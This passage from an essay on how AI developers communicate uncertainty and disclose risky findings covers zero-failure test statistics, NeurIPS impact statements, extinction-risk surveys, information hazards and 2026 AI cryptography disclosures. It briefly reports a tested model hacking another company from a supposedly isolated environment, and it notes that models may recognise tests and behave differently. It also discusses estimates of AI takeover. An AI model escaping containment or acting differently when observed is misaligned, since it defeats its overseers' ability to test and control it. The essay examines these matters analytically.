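6. **Say what would change the authors' minds.** The company might promise to withdraw the chatbot if pharmacists confirm two overdose recommendations in a month.

The sixth step is the one that gives outsiders something to hold the company to, provided the company takes it before release.

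Authors should also explain how they know that the conditions in step 3 hold. CBS News, in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026), reports that in July 2026 a model that OpenAI was testing hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI said it had been running the tests in an isolated environment. If a paper had said "We tested the model in isolation", the description would have been sincere, but readers who relied on it would have misjudged what the model could reach.

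### Four kinds of not knowing

The right wording depends on what kind of ignorance the authors are admitting. *Keep It Complex* (2010), written for a general scientific audience by Andy Stirling, whose work with Genus on the Collingridge dilemma came up earlier, distinguishes the kinds with two questions. It asks whether we have a sound basis for the probabilities, and whether we know and agree on the possible outcomes. The answers form a matrix with four cells.

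| Kind | Probabilities | Outcomes | Suitable wording | For the medicine chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | Known | Known | A rate, with its margin of error | "It gave a wrong dose in 0.2% of 50,000 checked answers" |
| Uncertainty | Not known | Known | A range or several scenarios, with the assumptions behind each | "Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, depending on how many people ask about children" |
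| Ambiguity | Known, or not the main problem | Disputed | The rival views side by side, without an average | "Doctors count a refusal to answer as safe, but some patients with no doctor count it as a harm" |
| Ignorance | Not known | Not all thought of | Plain words, plus a plan for noticing surprises and reversing course | "We will collect reports from pharmacists and can withdraw the chatbot within a day" |

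Stirling complains that experts are under pressure to treat everything as risk, because a single number is easy to act on. He recommends "plural and conditional" advice, meaning that experts give several answers and state what each depends on. The government scientists who were wrong about the Cumbrian sheep made roughly the mistake he criticizes, since they hadn't thought to ask about the important fact.

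One product can involve all four kinds, so authors should classify each claim about it separately. The chatbot's error rate on common painkillers may be a matter of risk, while the chatbot's effect on how often people see a doctor is unknown.

### What 300 clean trials show

Even the simplest cell of the matrix is easy to get wrong. If the company asks its chatbot 300 independent questions and sees no overdose recommendations, the true failure rate could still be above zero, so reporting it as zero would be a mistake.

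If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance that a single trial passes is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all 300 pass is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. To find the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence, set that chance equal to 5%:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%.

If the true failure rate were higher than 1%, a set of 300 tests would show no failures less than one time in twenty. With a million uses a day, a 1% rate means about 10,000 failures a day.

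That figure is an upper limit and not a forecast. The true rate may be far lower, but 300 trials can't distinguish between rates that would matter a great deal in practice:

| True failure rate | Chance that all 300 trials pass | Failures per million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 74% | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 97% | 100 |

Under what statisticians call the rule of three, *n* trials without a failure put the upper limit on the failure rate at about 3/*n*. To bring that limit down to one failure a day at a million uses a day, the company would need about three million trials without a failure.

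The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. If the testers wrote 30 questions and reworded each one ten times, and the chatbot treats all ten versions alike, they have effectively run 30 trials, and the upper limit is about 9.5%. The calculation also assumes that the testers notice every failure. If they catch only half, the original limit doubles to about 2%.

These problems at least have numerical remedies. Three others don't:

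- **Use unlike the tests.** The 1% limit applies to questions drawn from the same pool as the test questions. Frightened parents at 3 a.m. may ask different ones, and a malicious user will search for the questions that fail.
- **Models that recognise tests.** If a model can tell that it is being tested and behaves differently when it can, the trials measure only its behaviour under test. Running three million of them would make the limit smaller without making it more relevant.
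- **Harms nobody looked for.** A perfect score on overdoses is no evidence about dangerous combinations of medicines, or about people who stop seeing their doctor.

In Stirling's terms, the 300 trials deal with risk and leave the rest of the matrix untouched. The same questions apply to a system card in which a developer reports that its testers saw no instances of some dangerous behaviour. Readers need to know how many attempts the testers made, how varied those attempts were, whether the model showed signs of recognising the test, and which related behaviours nobody examined. For the medicine chatbot, an adequate entry might read:

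> In 300 separate English questions about adults, the model did not recommend more than the maximum daily dose. This is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 1%. We did not test long conversations, other languages or questions about children, and we do not know whether the model could tell that these were tests. One of our two outside pharmacists thinks the limit we used is too high for patients with kidney disease. We will withdraw the feature if pharmacists confirm two failures in any month.

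That is under a hundred words, so length is no excuse for leaving these things out.

### The NeurIPS experiment of 2020

AI researchers have tried making such statements compulsory. In 2020 the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest in the field, required authors to discuss the broader impact of their work, including possible harms. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) describes how the conference enforced this. Reviewers could flag a paper on ethical grounds, and 13 papers with strong technical reviews went to a pool of ethics advisers. The conference rejected four of them and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the statement or removed problematic data.

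The instructions were confusing. Authors read in one place that the conference could reject a paper for ethical reasons, and in another that it would not reject one solely because of its impact statement. The conference also supplied a sentence for theoretical work: "This work does not present any foreseeable societal consequence." Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) read 300 of the published statements for *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* and found that some authors had copied that sentence without giving a reason. They also cite the conference chairs, who reported that most submissions had a section of about 100 words and 9% had none. In a survey of 50 researchers that they cite, most had spent less than two hours on their statements.

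About 64% of the 300 statements mentioned who might be affected, and together they covered a wide range of effects. But the most common theme was efficiency (30%), which authors often treated as good in itself. Bias came up in 24% of statements, privacy in 19%, the environment in 10% and jobs in 6%. Only 10% indicated when effects might appear, usually only as "immediate" or "long-term". Just under a quarter indicated who should deal with the problems.

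In 27 statements, authors argued that their work was too theoretical to have foreseeable, negative or ethical consequences. In another 30, authors whose work was also theoretical described possible consequences or said that there might be indirect ones. Researchers can evidently think about the effects of theoretical work, though some theory is further from any use than other theory.

Another weakness was that authors generally wrote their statements after finishing the research, when they could no longer change it. But starting earlier might not have been enough. Prunkl and colleagues describe an experiment in which EPSRC, the British funder behind the AREA framework, asked nanoscience researchers to list risks in their grant applications. Most listed minor ones such as laboratory safety, and none addressed future effects on society. In interviews, applicants said they felt "out of their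 depth". Those who had looked at larger effects had brought in specialists from other disciplines.

NeurIPS later replaced the separate statement with a checklist. Do, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *That's important, but*, describe the checklist as offering more guidance and adaptability, both of which authors had lacked in 2020. It is probably better than the statement at stopping people from forgetting a topic, but it probably doesn't make them think harder. Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford (2020), in *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment*, had already warned that checklists tend to be general and can narrow the range of harms people imagine.

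Do and colleagues also interviewed 20 computer scientists at North American universities. The interviewees generally thought it was important to anticipate unintended consequences but rarely did so, because they had no method and because publishing quickly helps academic careers. A checklist would help a little with the lack of method, but it wouldn't change the incentive to publish quickly.

### Signs of a failed statement

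Boyarskaya and colleagues read 35 of the NeurIPS papers before the conference and catalogued the problems they found. Their catalogue and the larger sample that Nanayakkara and colleagues read show readers several things to look for.

| Sign | Wording from a 2020 statement | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Boilerplate | "This work does not present any foreseeable societal consequence" | Any reason specific to the work |
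| Benefits only | "no one is put at disadvantage from this research" | The people who might lose |
| Blame placed on users | "it really depends on the motivation of the users" | Design choices that make misuse easier or harder |
| Certainty without evidence | "it will not bring about any negative ethical or societal consequences" | An admission that the authors could be wrong |
| Unrelated benefits that "outweigh" harms | The positive impact "far outweighs" risks "further downstream" | A separate account of each harm and who bears it |

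A sentence is probably boilerplate if it would be equally true in a different paper, as "Any technology can be misused" would be.

Statements that blame users are harder to judge, because users do cause some harms. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, nearly 25% of the AI researchers' answers about their greatest worry mentioned misuse, overuse or uncritical use. The team sees this as a familiar habit of treating a technology and its makers as neutral. But a researcher can worry about misuse and still accept responsibility for it. The statement fails when its authors mention bad users without saying what they themselves did to make misuse harder.

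### Public estimates of catastrophe

Researchers also state their uncertainty in interviews and on social media, most often as a single probability of disaster. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), posted that he put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. According to CBS News, he added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Financial Express, in *'AI could kill all humans'*, reports that the figure was his own, not Anthropic's, and that he later described the risk from current models as low.

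By the six steps above, Hubinger's post does well on the claim, because it gives a definite event and a deadline and makes clear whose opinion it is. It does poorly on nearly everything else, since he didn't explain how he got the number or what would raise or lower it. "More than 10%" also has no upper limit, so it could mean 11% or 90%.

Gold (2026), a software engineer, objected in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that when an alignment lead says "10%", the public takes it as an expert estimate. Nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and no field has a track record of predicting one. Gold wants researchers to explain how things could go wrong and leave out the numbers.

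Gold is right that a bare percentage sounds as authoritative as one from a field that has data. But leaving the number out makes a warning vaguer without making it better founded. "A serious risk" could mean 0.1% or 50%, and those call for different decisions about whether to release a model. It is better to keep the number, call it a personal judgement and give the reasoning. Gold's point that Hubinger graduated only in 2019 is weaker, since a longer career wouldn't have supplied any data on extinction either.

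A risk estimate is much more useful when it states its conditions. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on the OpenAI Foundation's board, gave such an estimate in a series of lectures in late 2026, published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026). He thinks the chance of an AI takeover would be something like a coin flip if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could, and he hopes they will do better. An unconditional estimate mixes a belief about the technology with a guess about how companies and governments will behave. Christiano separates the two, so listeners can see that the risk depends partly on what people choose to do.

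Different people's estimates of the chance of "doom" from AI are hard to compare. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures from below 0.01% for Yann LeCun to 99.9% for Roman Yampolskiy, both well-known AI researchers, but warns that the word can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or some wider catastrophe. Even one person's figures can be hard to reconcile. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work on neural networks, as suggesting a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years, and elsewhere as putting "the existential threat" above 50%, though he may have been answering two different questions.

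Researchers can also decline to give a number and still be useful. The mathematician Timothy Gowers, for example, agreed in 2026 to join the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), he explains that he joined because he did not know how worried he ought to be and, with such high stakes, wanted as many people as possible to think about it. He notes that cutting the probability of extinction by 0.1% would save over eight million lives in expectation. The 0.1% is hypothetical, but the argument holds without knowing the total risk, as long as a small reduction is achievable.

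### Whether surveys of probabilities inform or mislead

Estimates from a few thousand researchers might be more reliable than one researcher's. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023 and randomly assigned each of them one of three questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

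| Question | Median | Mean | Width of the middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caused by future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% | 19 percentage points |
| Caused by human inability to control advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% | 29 points |
| Caused by future AI advances within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% | 19.9 points |

The median in the second row, for extinction caused by losing control of AI, is twice the median for extinction caused by AI advances of any kind. This is odd, because losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the wording seems to have affected the answers. Grace and colleagues acknowledge such effects, citing a study by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed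 by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were lower when people first saw examples of unlikely events, such as being killed by lightning.

O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for probabilities at all. They argue that doing so treats researchers as having privileged access to the future, and that such surveys "mask the uncertainty and diversity" that are normal in science. In their own survey, only about 3% of respondents named existential risk as their greatest worry. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich made a related criticism in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, doubting that most respondents to that survey had done a careful risk analysis.

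Katja Grace, who runs the probability surveys, defends them in AI Impacts' *FAQ: Expert Survey on Progress in AI methodology*. Her best argument is that policy already rests on guesses about the future, and that the open guesses of many informed people are often better than the unspoken guesses of whoever is in charge. The surveys also showed that some people who work in AI take extinction seriously, contrary to a common assumption. She does not claim that the forecasts are reliable, and concedes that it isn't clear how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction.

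She also thinks her method is sounder than O'Donovan's. About 15% of the people she contacted took part, compared with 4% in O'Donovan's survey, and she paid respondents and didn't mention risk in the invitation. To check whether worried people had inflated the result, her team looked separately at respondents who had thought little about the subject. Their median was also 5%. This is good evidence against one kind of bias, but the opinions of people who have barely considered a question are weak forecasts.

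The two surveys' results conflict less than their authors' views do. Someone can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry most about fake news, so neither result refutes the other. Grace and colleagues published the full spread of answers, which shows the disagreement among researchers. Depending on the question, between 41% and 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%. A journalist or campaigner who reports "experts say 5%" leaves out that disagreement. Reporting O'Donovan's result as "only 3% worry about extinction" can mislead in the same way.

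Survey results also depend on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5% from a self-selected audience at Harvard that answered a version of Grace's first question before the event began. Differences in wording and more than two years of AI progress may explain part of the gap between this figure and Grace's, but a reader who saw only the headline number would not know how the organisers had found the respondents.

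Anyone who runs such a survey should publish the distribution and the exact wording, and ask for reasons as well as numbers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), for example, reports that 78% of the AI experts surveyed agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as resources. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from unfamiliarity with the arguments, which a median would not show.

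### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Developers may fear that a candid statement will make people trust them less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this fear in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a field experiment on the BBC News website with 1,531.

In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about UK unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. One group saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Another also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000). Instead of a range, the last group read that there was "some uncertainty" and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". The table gives the differences from the first group as Cohen's *d*, which is the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is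 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Outcome | Numerical range | Vague words |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | 0.45 higher | 1.17 higher |
| Trust in the number | 0.17 lower, not significant | 0.75 lower |
| Trust in the report's writers | 0.02 higher, not significant | 0.28 lower |

People noticed the range but did not lose trust in the writers because of it, whereas the vague sentence considerably reduced their trust in the number. A second experiment replicated the results for trust in the number but not the loss of trust in the source, so that loss is less certain. A non-significant result doesn't prove that ranges have no effect on trust, and the first experiment's data are compatible with a small loss.

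*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar experiment in 12 countries during the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic. The 10,519 participants read that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. They saw this figure alone, with a range of 10% to 34%, or with a vague warning of uncertainty. The range slightly lowered trust in the number but did not affect trust in its source, while vague warnings could reduce both. A follow-up with 2,309 people in Britain found that ranges had a similarly small effect on trust when the figures were projections of future deaths, which makes the finding more relevant to AI.

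Individual readers' reactions vary around these averages. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (2019) reviews earlier studies in which 25–49% of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8–20% took it as a sign of the opposite. None of these experiments involved a company describing a product it wanted to sell, and readers may judge a frontier developer more harshly than a statistics office.

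Ranges do little harm to trust, but a developer using Stirling's matrix can honestly give one only for risk and some cases of uncertainty. Ignorance has to be expressed in words, and a developer might be tempted to invent a range because it sounds more competent. However, the sentences in these experiments were deliberately vague. Readers may react quite differently to a specific admission such as "We did not test questions about children," which tells them exactly where the gap is.

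A loss of trust is sometimes the correct response, since people should rely less on a poor estimate. The more serious danger for a developer is to sound certain and then be wrong. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* (2025) describes an experiment by Batteux and colleagues on Covid-19 vaccines. Participants heard a government representative describe the vaccines' efficacy with more or less certainty, then learned that the vaccines worked less well than stated. Trust generally fell, but it fell less among those who had heard about the uncertainty at the start.

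## Deciding what to publish, to whom and when

Admitting uncertainty rarely helps an attacker, but publishing precise details sometimes does. Suppose testers discover a question that reliably makes the medicine chatbot recommend a fatal dose. If the company publishes the wording, it warns patients but also shows anyone who wants to hurt somebody how to get that dose from the chatbot. If it says nothing, patients keep trusting the chatbot, and rival companies whose products have the same flaw don't know to look for it.

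The company can work through five questions in order:

1. What could the finding do in the wrong hands?
2. Who can repair the weakness, and how long would they need?
3. How soon will somebody else find it?
4. Can the company release part of it, such as a warning without the wording?
5. Who should decide?

Most findings give attackers nothing useful, so researchers can publish them without considering the other questions. The chatbot flaw needs more thought. The company can probably repair its own product in days, but its rivals may need longer, and a curious user could find the question by chance at any time. It would make sense to withdraw the feature, tell the rivals privately, warn patients at once to check doses with a pharmacist, and publish the question's wording a few weeks later.

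### Information hazards

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "information hazard" in *Information Hazards* (2011). Three of the types he described are especially relevant to publication.

| Type | What spreads | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data hazard | Specific details | The genetic sequence of a lethal virus |
| Idea hazard | A general idea, without the details | The idea that a nuclear chain reaction could power a bomb |
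| Attention hazard | The knowledge that some available idea is worth pursuing | Repeated official warnings about one kind of weapon |

Leaving out the details removes only the data hazard. In 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, wrote in a memo that the group had become aware of chemical and biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. Those warnings contained no instructions. News that somebody has solved a hard research problem can also be valuable, because everyone else learns that working on it is likely to succeed.

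### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Publishing research usually helps both attackers and defenders, so the important question is which it helps more. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe set out a way to answer this in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020). Attackers gain most when they have the skill to use the knowledge and would not have obtained it otherwise. Defenders gain most when a solution exists, publication leads more people to look for it, and it can spread easily.

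In computer security, this comparison often favours disclosure, because a company that learns of a bug can write a fix and send it to millions of machines overnight. Shevlane and Dafoe warned AI researchers against assuming the same of their own work. If a program can imitate a relative's voice on the telephone, the weakness is people's habit of trusting familiar voices, which nobody can fix with a software update.

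Even when a fix exists, security researchers usually tell the people responsible about a flaw before they tell the public. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for software bugs, normally gives a company 90 days before publishing the details. Without a deadline, a company could keep a bug secret indefinitely and would have less reason to fix it. In 2025 the team also began announcing, about a week after reporting a bug, which product was affected and when the deadline would expire.

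Coordinated disclosure of this kind works best when one company controls the product. It is much harder when thousands of organisations have to make the repair themselves, because telling all of them is almost the same as telling the public.

### Bird flu in 2011 and 2012

In 2011 Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could pass between ferrets through the air. Ferrets catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. The research might therefore have shown an attacker how to make the virus spread more easily, but it could also tell health officials which mutations to watch for in wild birds.

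The NIH had funded both groups, which gave the US government some leverage. In December 2011 its biosecurity advisory board recommended that the journals publish the conclusions without the methods. Officials planned to give the full details to researchers and health authorities who needed them, but they failed to find a workable way to do it. Fouchier had also already described his result at a conference that September.

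Flu researchers paused this kind of work in January 2012, initially for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. In March, after considering revised papers and new information, the board voted unanimously in favour of publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and 12–6 in favour of publishing Fouchier's. The Dutch government insisted that Fouchier get an export licence before sending his manuscript abroad, and granted one in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

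Nobody is known to have used either paper to cause an outbreak, but as Fredrickson argued about Asilomar, a good outcome doesn't prove that a decision was sensible at the time. The clearer lesson is about timing, because the board first considered the question after the experiments were complete and journals had the papers, when it could recommend only how much to print.

### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI had more control over the release of its language model GPT-2, because it owned the model. In February 2019 it described the full model but released only a small version, because it feared that people would use the full one for fake news, impersonation and spam. It released larger versions in May and August, and in November it released the full model, which has 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). By then, OpenAI had worked with outside researchers to study misuse and ways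 to detect the model's output, and it reported no strong evidence of misuse.

OpenAI's delay kept the technology from others for only six months. In August two recent graduates of Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own version of the full-sized model, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of computing.

Critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get publicity, and complained that withholding the model kept academics from studying it. The lack of visible misuse is consistent with the danger having been exaggerated, but also with the delay having given people time to prepare. GPT-2 looks harmless now, although OpenAI could not be sure of that in February 2019. A staged release also has the advantage that a developer can always publish more later, but can't retrieve a model that strangers have downloaded.

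### The Partnership on AI's recommendations

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies, universities and campaign groups, wanted researchers to think about these choices before a paper was ready. Its *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) makes six recommendations.

| Who | What they should do |
|---|---|
| Individual researchers | Report more in their papers, including possible harms |
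| Individual researchers | Make discussion of consequences a normal part of research |
| Research leaders | Review possible consequences earlier in a project |
| Research leaders | Commend researchers who identify harmful consequences |
| Conferences and journals | Include engagement with consequences in peer review |
| Conferences and journals | Set up a separate review process for risky papers |

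The bird flu dispute and the NeurIPS impact statements both support earlier review. The advice to commend researchers who find problems is also sensible, because someone who reports that their own project is dangerous may be giving up a publication.

The recommendations to conferences and journals are limited because editors can only review what authors submit. Frontier developers make many of their most sensitive discoveries while testing unreleased models, and they may never write a paper about them. In those cases, the company's leaders, and any government they choose to tell, decide what to disclose.

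### The cryptography findings of 2026

Encryption relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set but should take impossibly long to solve. Large quantum computers could solve some of the problems behind older methods, so governments and companies were already moving to "post-quantum" standards based on different mathematics when AI gave them another reason to hurry in 2026.

In July, Anthropic published improved attacks on two algorithms: HAWK, a post-quantum digital signature scheme, and a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's researchers developed them using its restricted-access model, Claude Mythos Preview. The decision to publish was fairly easy because neither attack affected a system in actual use.

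In a harder case, the US government had been in private talks since the summer with Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026). The companies told the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks and protects codes, and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

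The first official public notice came on 2 December. PBS News' *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026) reports that the NSA announced AI companies had disclosed "recent discoveries that impact the security" of some cryptography in current use. The agency didn't name the algorithms, but it urged the owners of the most sensitive US networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum methods. In a joint statement the same day, the NSA and two other US bodies said there was no immediate and widespread threat.

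Those messages are compatible. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* explains that some hardware is difficult or impossible to update after purchase. An organisation that buys such equipment today could still be vulnerable years from now.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed the discovery on 3 December. Ollie Whitehouse, its chief technology officer, called the discovery new and valid and said the NCSC had learned of it from the United States through classified channels (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He didn't expect criminals to be able to exploit it. He said questions about who had made the discovery and why the details were secret were "for NSA". The prime minister, Andy Burnham, told reporters that people should be concerned but not alarmed about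 the speed of AI, according to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*.

Two days later the companies issued a joint statement on OpenAI's website confirming their part. While testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They said the findings did not affect the US post-quantum standards or pose an immediate threat to the public.

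| Who learned | What they learned | When |
|---|---|---|
| US government | The companies' progress and the weaknesses | In private, in talks that began in the summer |
| NCSC | Enough to call the discovery new and valid | By 3 December, through classified channels |
| Public | That discoveries by AI companies affected some cryptography in use | 2 December |
| Public | That OpenAI and Anthropic had each found weaknesses | 5 December, from the companies themselves |
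| Public | The algorithms, methods and exact dates of discovery | No date announced |

The companies did well to tell a government that could coordinate repairs, restrict access to the findings and warn the public without publishing an attack. But coordinated disclosure normally includes a timetable for releasing the details, and the companies gave none. They also didn't say when they discovered the weaknesses, so outsiders can't check whether they reported them "promptly".

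Outsiders also can't tell how much to hurry. OpenAI and Anthropic brought forward their move to post-quantum cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027. The NCSC, which also knew something about the discovery, kept its timetable, which gives organisations until the end of 2030 to move their highest-priority systems. Perhaps AI companies are more attractive targets or can move faster, but a hospital's head of computing has no way to judge which date is the better guide.

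According to the public accounts, the companies and the US government made the decision. The accounts mention no role for hospitals, banks or ordinary users. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said it had no inside information. The NCSC learned of the discovery from the NSA, and a government without such a close relationship might have learned of it from the news. Secrecy about the method is easy to justify, but it is harder to see why nobody representing the people at risk could have helped decide how long the secrecy should last.

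### The reported request to stop

*NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a New York Times report of 3 December. People familiar with the matter told the newspaper that, weeks earlier, the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop their cryptography research and to confine any further work to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency. Neither company nor the NSA had publicly confirmed the request. VandeHei also reports a request to pause, and adds that it is unclear whether every company complied and that intelligence officials fear China could steal the work.

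In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. The news agency AFP took this as apparent confirmation that the companies were still testing encryption (*Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat*, Khaleej Times, 2026).

Goldwasser makes a good argument against a pause meant to stop adversaries from finding the weaknesses independently. The weaknesses existed before anyone looked for them, American companies aren't the only ones with capable laboratories, and defenders can't prepare for weaknesses they haven't been told about.

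The argument against pausing this research is less convincing as an answer to the fear of theft. A laboratory that works out how to attack a widely used algorithm has results worth stealing, and a pause would keep it from producing them. OpenAI and Anthropic said they had tightened security around their most capable models, but they gave no details that would let outsiders assess the change. Confining the research to a small team seems better than either stopping it completely or continuing as before, because the search for weaknesses could go on while fewer people had access to the results.

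Both sides also have interests of their own. The companies sell their models partly on mathematical ability, and the NSA gathers intelligence by breaking other people's codes, so it might benefit from keeping a weakness secret. These interests are a reason to involve someone else in the decision, even if both sides are acting in good faith.

### When a warning helps

A simple model shows when it is worth issuing a warning without details. Let *r* be the average number of times a year that attackers would independently rediscover a weakness, and let *T* be the number of years that defenders need to repair it. If rediscoveries happen at random and at a constant rate, the chance of at least one before the repair is

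1 − exp(−*rT*).

The numbers that follow are invented. If *r* is 0.5, or one rediscovery every two years on average, and the repair time *T* is 1.5 years, then *rT* is 0.75 and the chance of rediscovery before repair is 53%.

Now suppose the company issues a warning. Defenders hurry and finish in half a year, but attackers learn that there is something to find, so *r* doubles to 1. The chance falls to 39%. Other effects on attackers give different results:

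| Effect of the warning on *r* | New *r* | Chance of rediscovery before repair, with *T* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 22% |
| Doubles | 1 | 39% |
| Triples | 1.5 | 53% |
| Multiplies by five | 2.5 | 71% |

The result depends only on *r* multiplied by *T*, so the warning helps if it shortens the repair by a larger factor than it speeds up attackers. Here it cuts the repair time to a third, so it helps if it raises *r* by less than a factor of three. A company can compare these two effects without knowing *r*, which is very hard to estimate.

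The chance of rediscovery is arguably the wrong thing to minimise, however. An attacker who finds the weakness a day before the repair can do much less damage than one who finds it a year before. The expected time during which an attacker could use the weakness is

*T* − (1 − exp(−*rT*))/*r*.

In the example, this is about 5.3 months without a warning and 1.3 months with one. By this measure, the warning would have to multiply *r* by about 36 before it did more harm than good. The case for warning people is therefore stronger than it appears from the percentages alone, provided that the warning speeds up repairs.

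If no repair exists, *T* stays the same and the warning only encourages attackers. This is one reason a dangerous virus is a harder case than encryption, which already has a replacement.

The model also treats *r* as constant, but better AI will probably make rediscovery easier each year, which is a reason to start repairs sooner. It assumes that everyone finishes the repair on the same day, but a large technology company may finish years before a hospital with old equipment. It assumes that anyone who rediscovers the weakness can exploit it, but an attack may still need enormous computing power. It leaves out theft and any harm from the warning itself, such as panic or mistakes by engineers working in a hurry.

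For encryption, the most serious omission is that attackers can record messages now and decrypt them later. A repair protects future messages but not those already recorded, so secrets that must be kept for decades may be at risk however quickly the repair arrives.

Real cases give only rough evidence about rediscovery. Outsiders needed six months to reproduce GPT-2, but OpenAI had described what it had built. In the cryptography case, two companies separately found weaknesses in what they called "recent months". They didn't say whether the weaknesses were the same, but if they were, an adversary with similar models might well find them soon.

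There is better evidence that the NSA's warning sped up repairs. CNA's *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning* reports that on 4 December both companies said they would move away from P-256, a widely used component of older encryption. Google said that after 15 March Chrome would show a full-page warning on sites whose certificates depend on P-256. Mozilla had no inside information, so it was presumably responding to public information.

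### Partial disclosure that gives too much away

The same report shows how a vague warning can also help attackers. Experts searched the NSA's announcement for clues, and several cryptographers pointed to P-256. Nobody has confirmed that guess, and one cryptography consultant told Reuters that the browser makers' moves did not indicate a practical break. If the guess is right, the NSA helped attackers narrow their search within two days. Otherwise, defenders may be concentrating on the wrong thing.

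A week earlier, a partial disclosure had failed more clearly. It concerned four papers by Anthropic on lattices, the mathematics behind some post-quantum standards, and was unrelated to the weaknesses that prompted the NSA's warning. Eurasia Review's *When AI Makes News Faster Than Science Can Explain It* reports that Anthropic had given the papers to outside cryptographers on 16 November. Ten days later, *Nature* published an article about a rumoured breakthrough, and by the weekend people were speculating that AI had broken RSA-2048, a widely used encryption method.

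The blogger thezvi reports in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* that the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Charles Hoskinson then posted a hash of the main paper's title on 29 November. Hoskinson said he knew about Anthropic's work from a briefing. A hash is a code that a computer calculates from a text. Nobody can simply reverse the calculation, but anyone can guess a title, calculate its hash and see whether the codes match. Adding secret random characters to the title before hashing it would have made guessing useless, but Hoskinson hadn't done this, and by the next morning somebody had recovered the title.

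The papers Anthropic published that evening were much less alarming than the rumours. The main result was a quantum attack that beats earlier methods only for keys far larger than anyone uses. The mathematician Elliot Glazer blamed the unnecessary panic on the people who had kept the secret.

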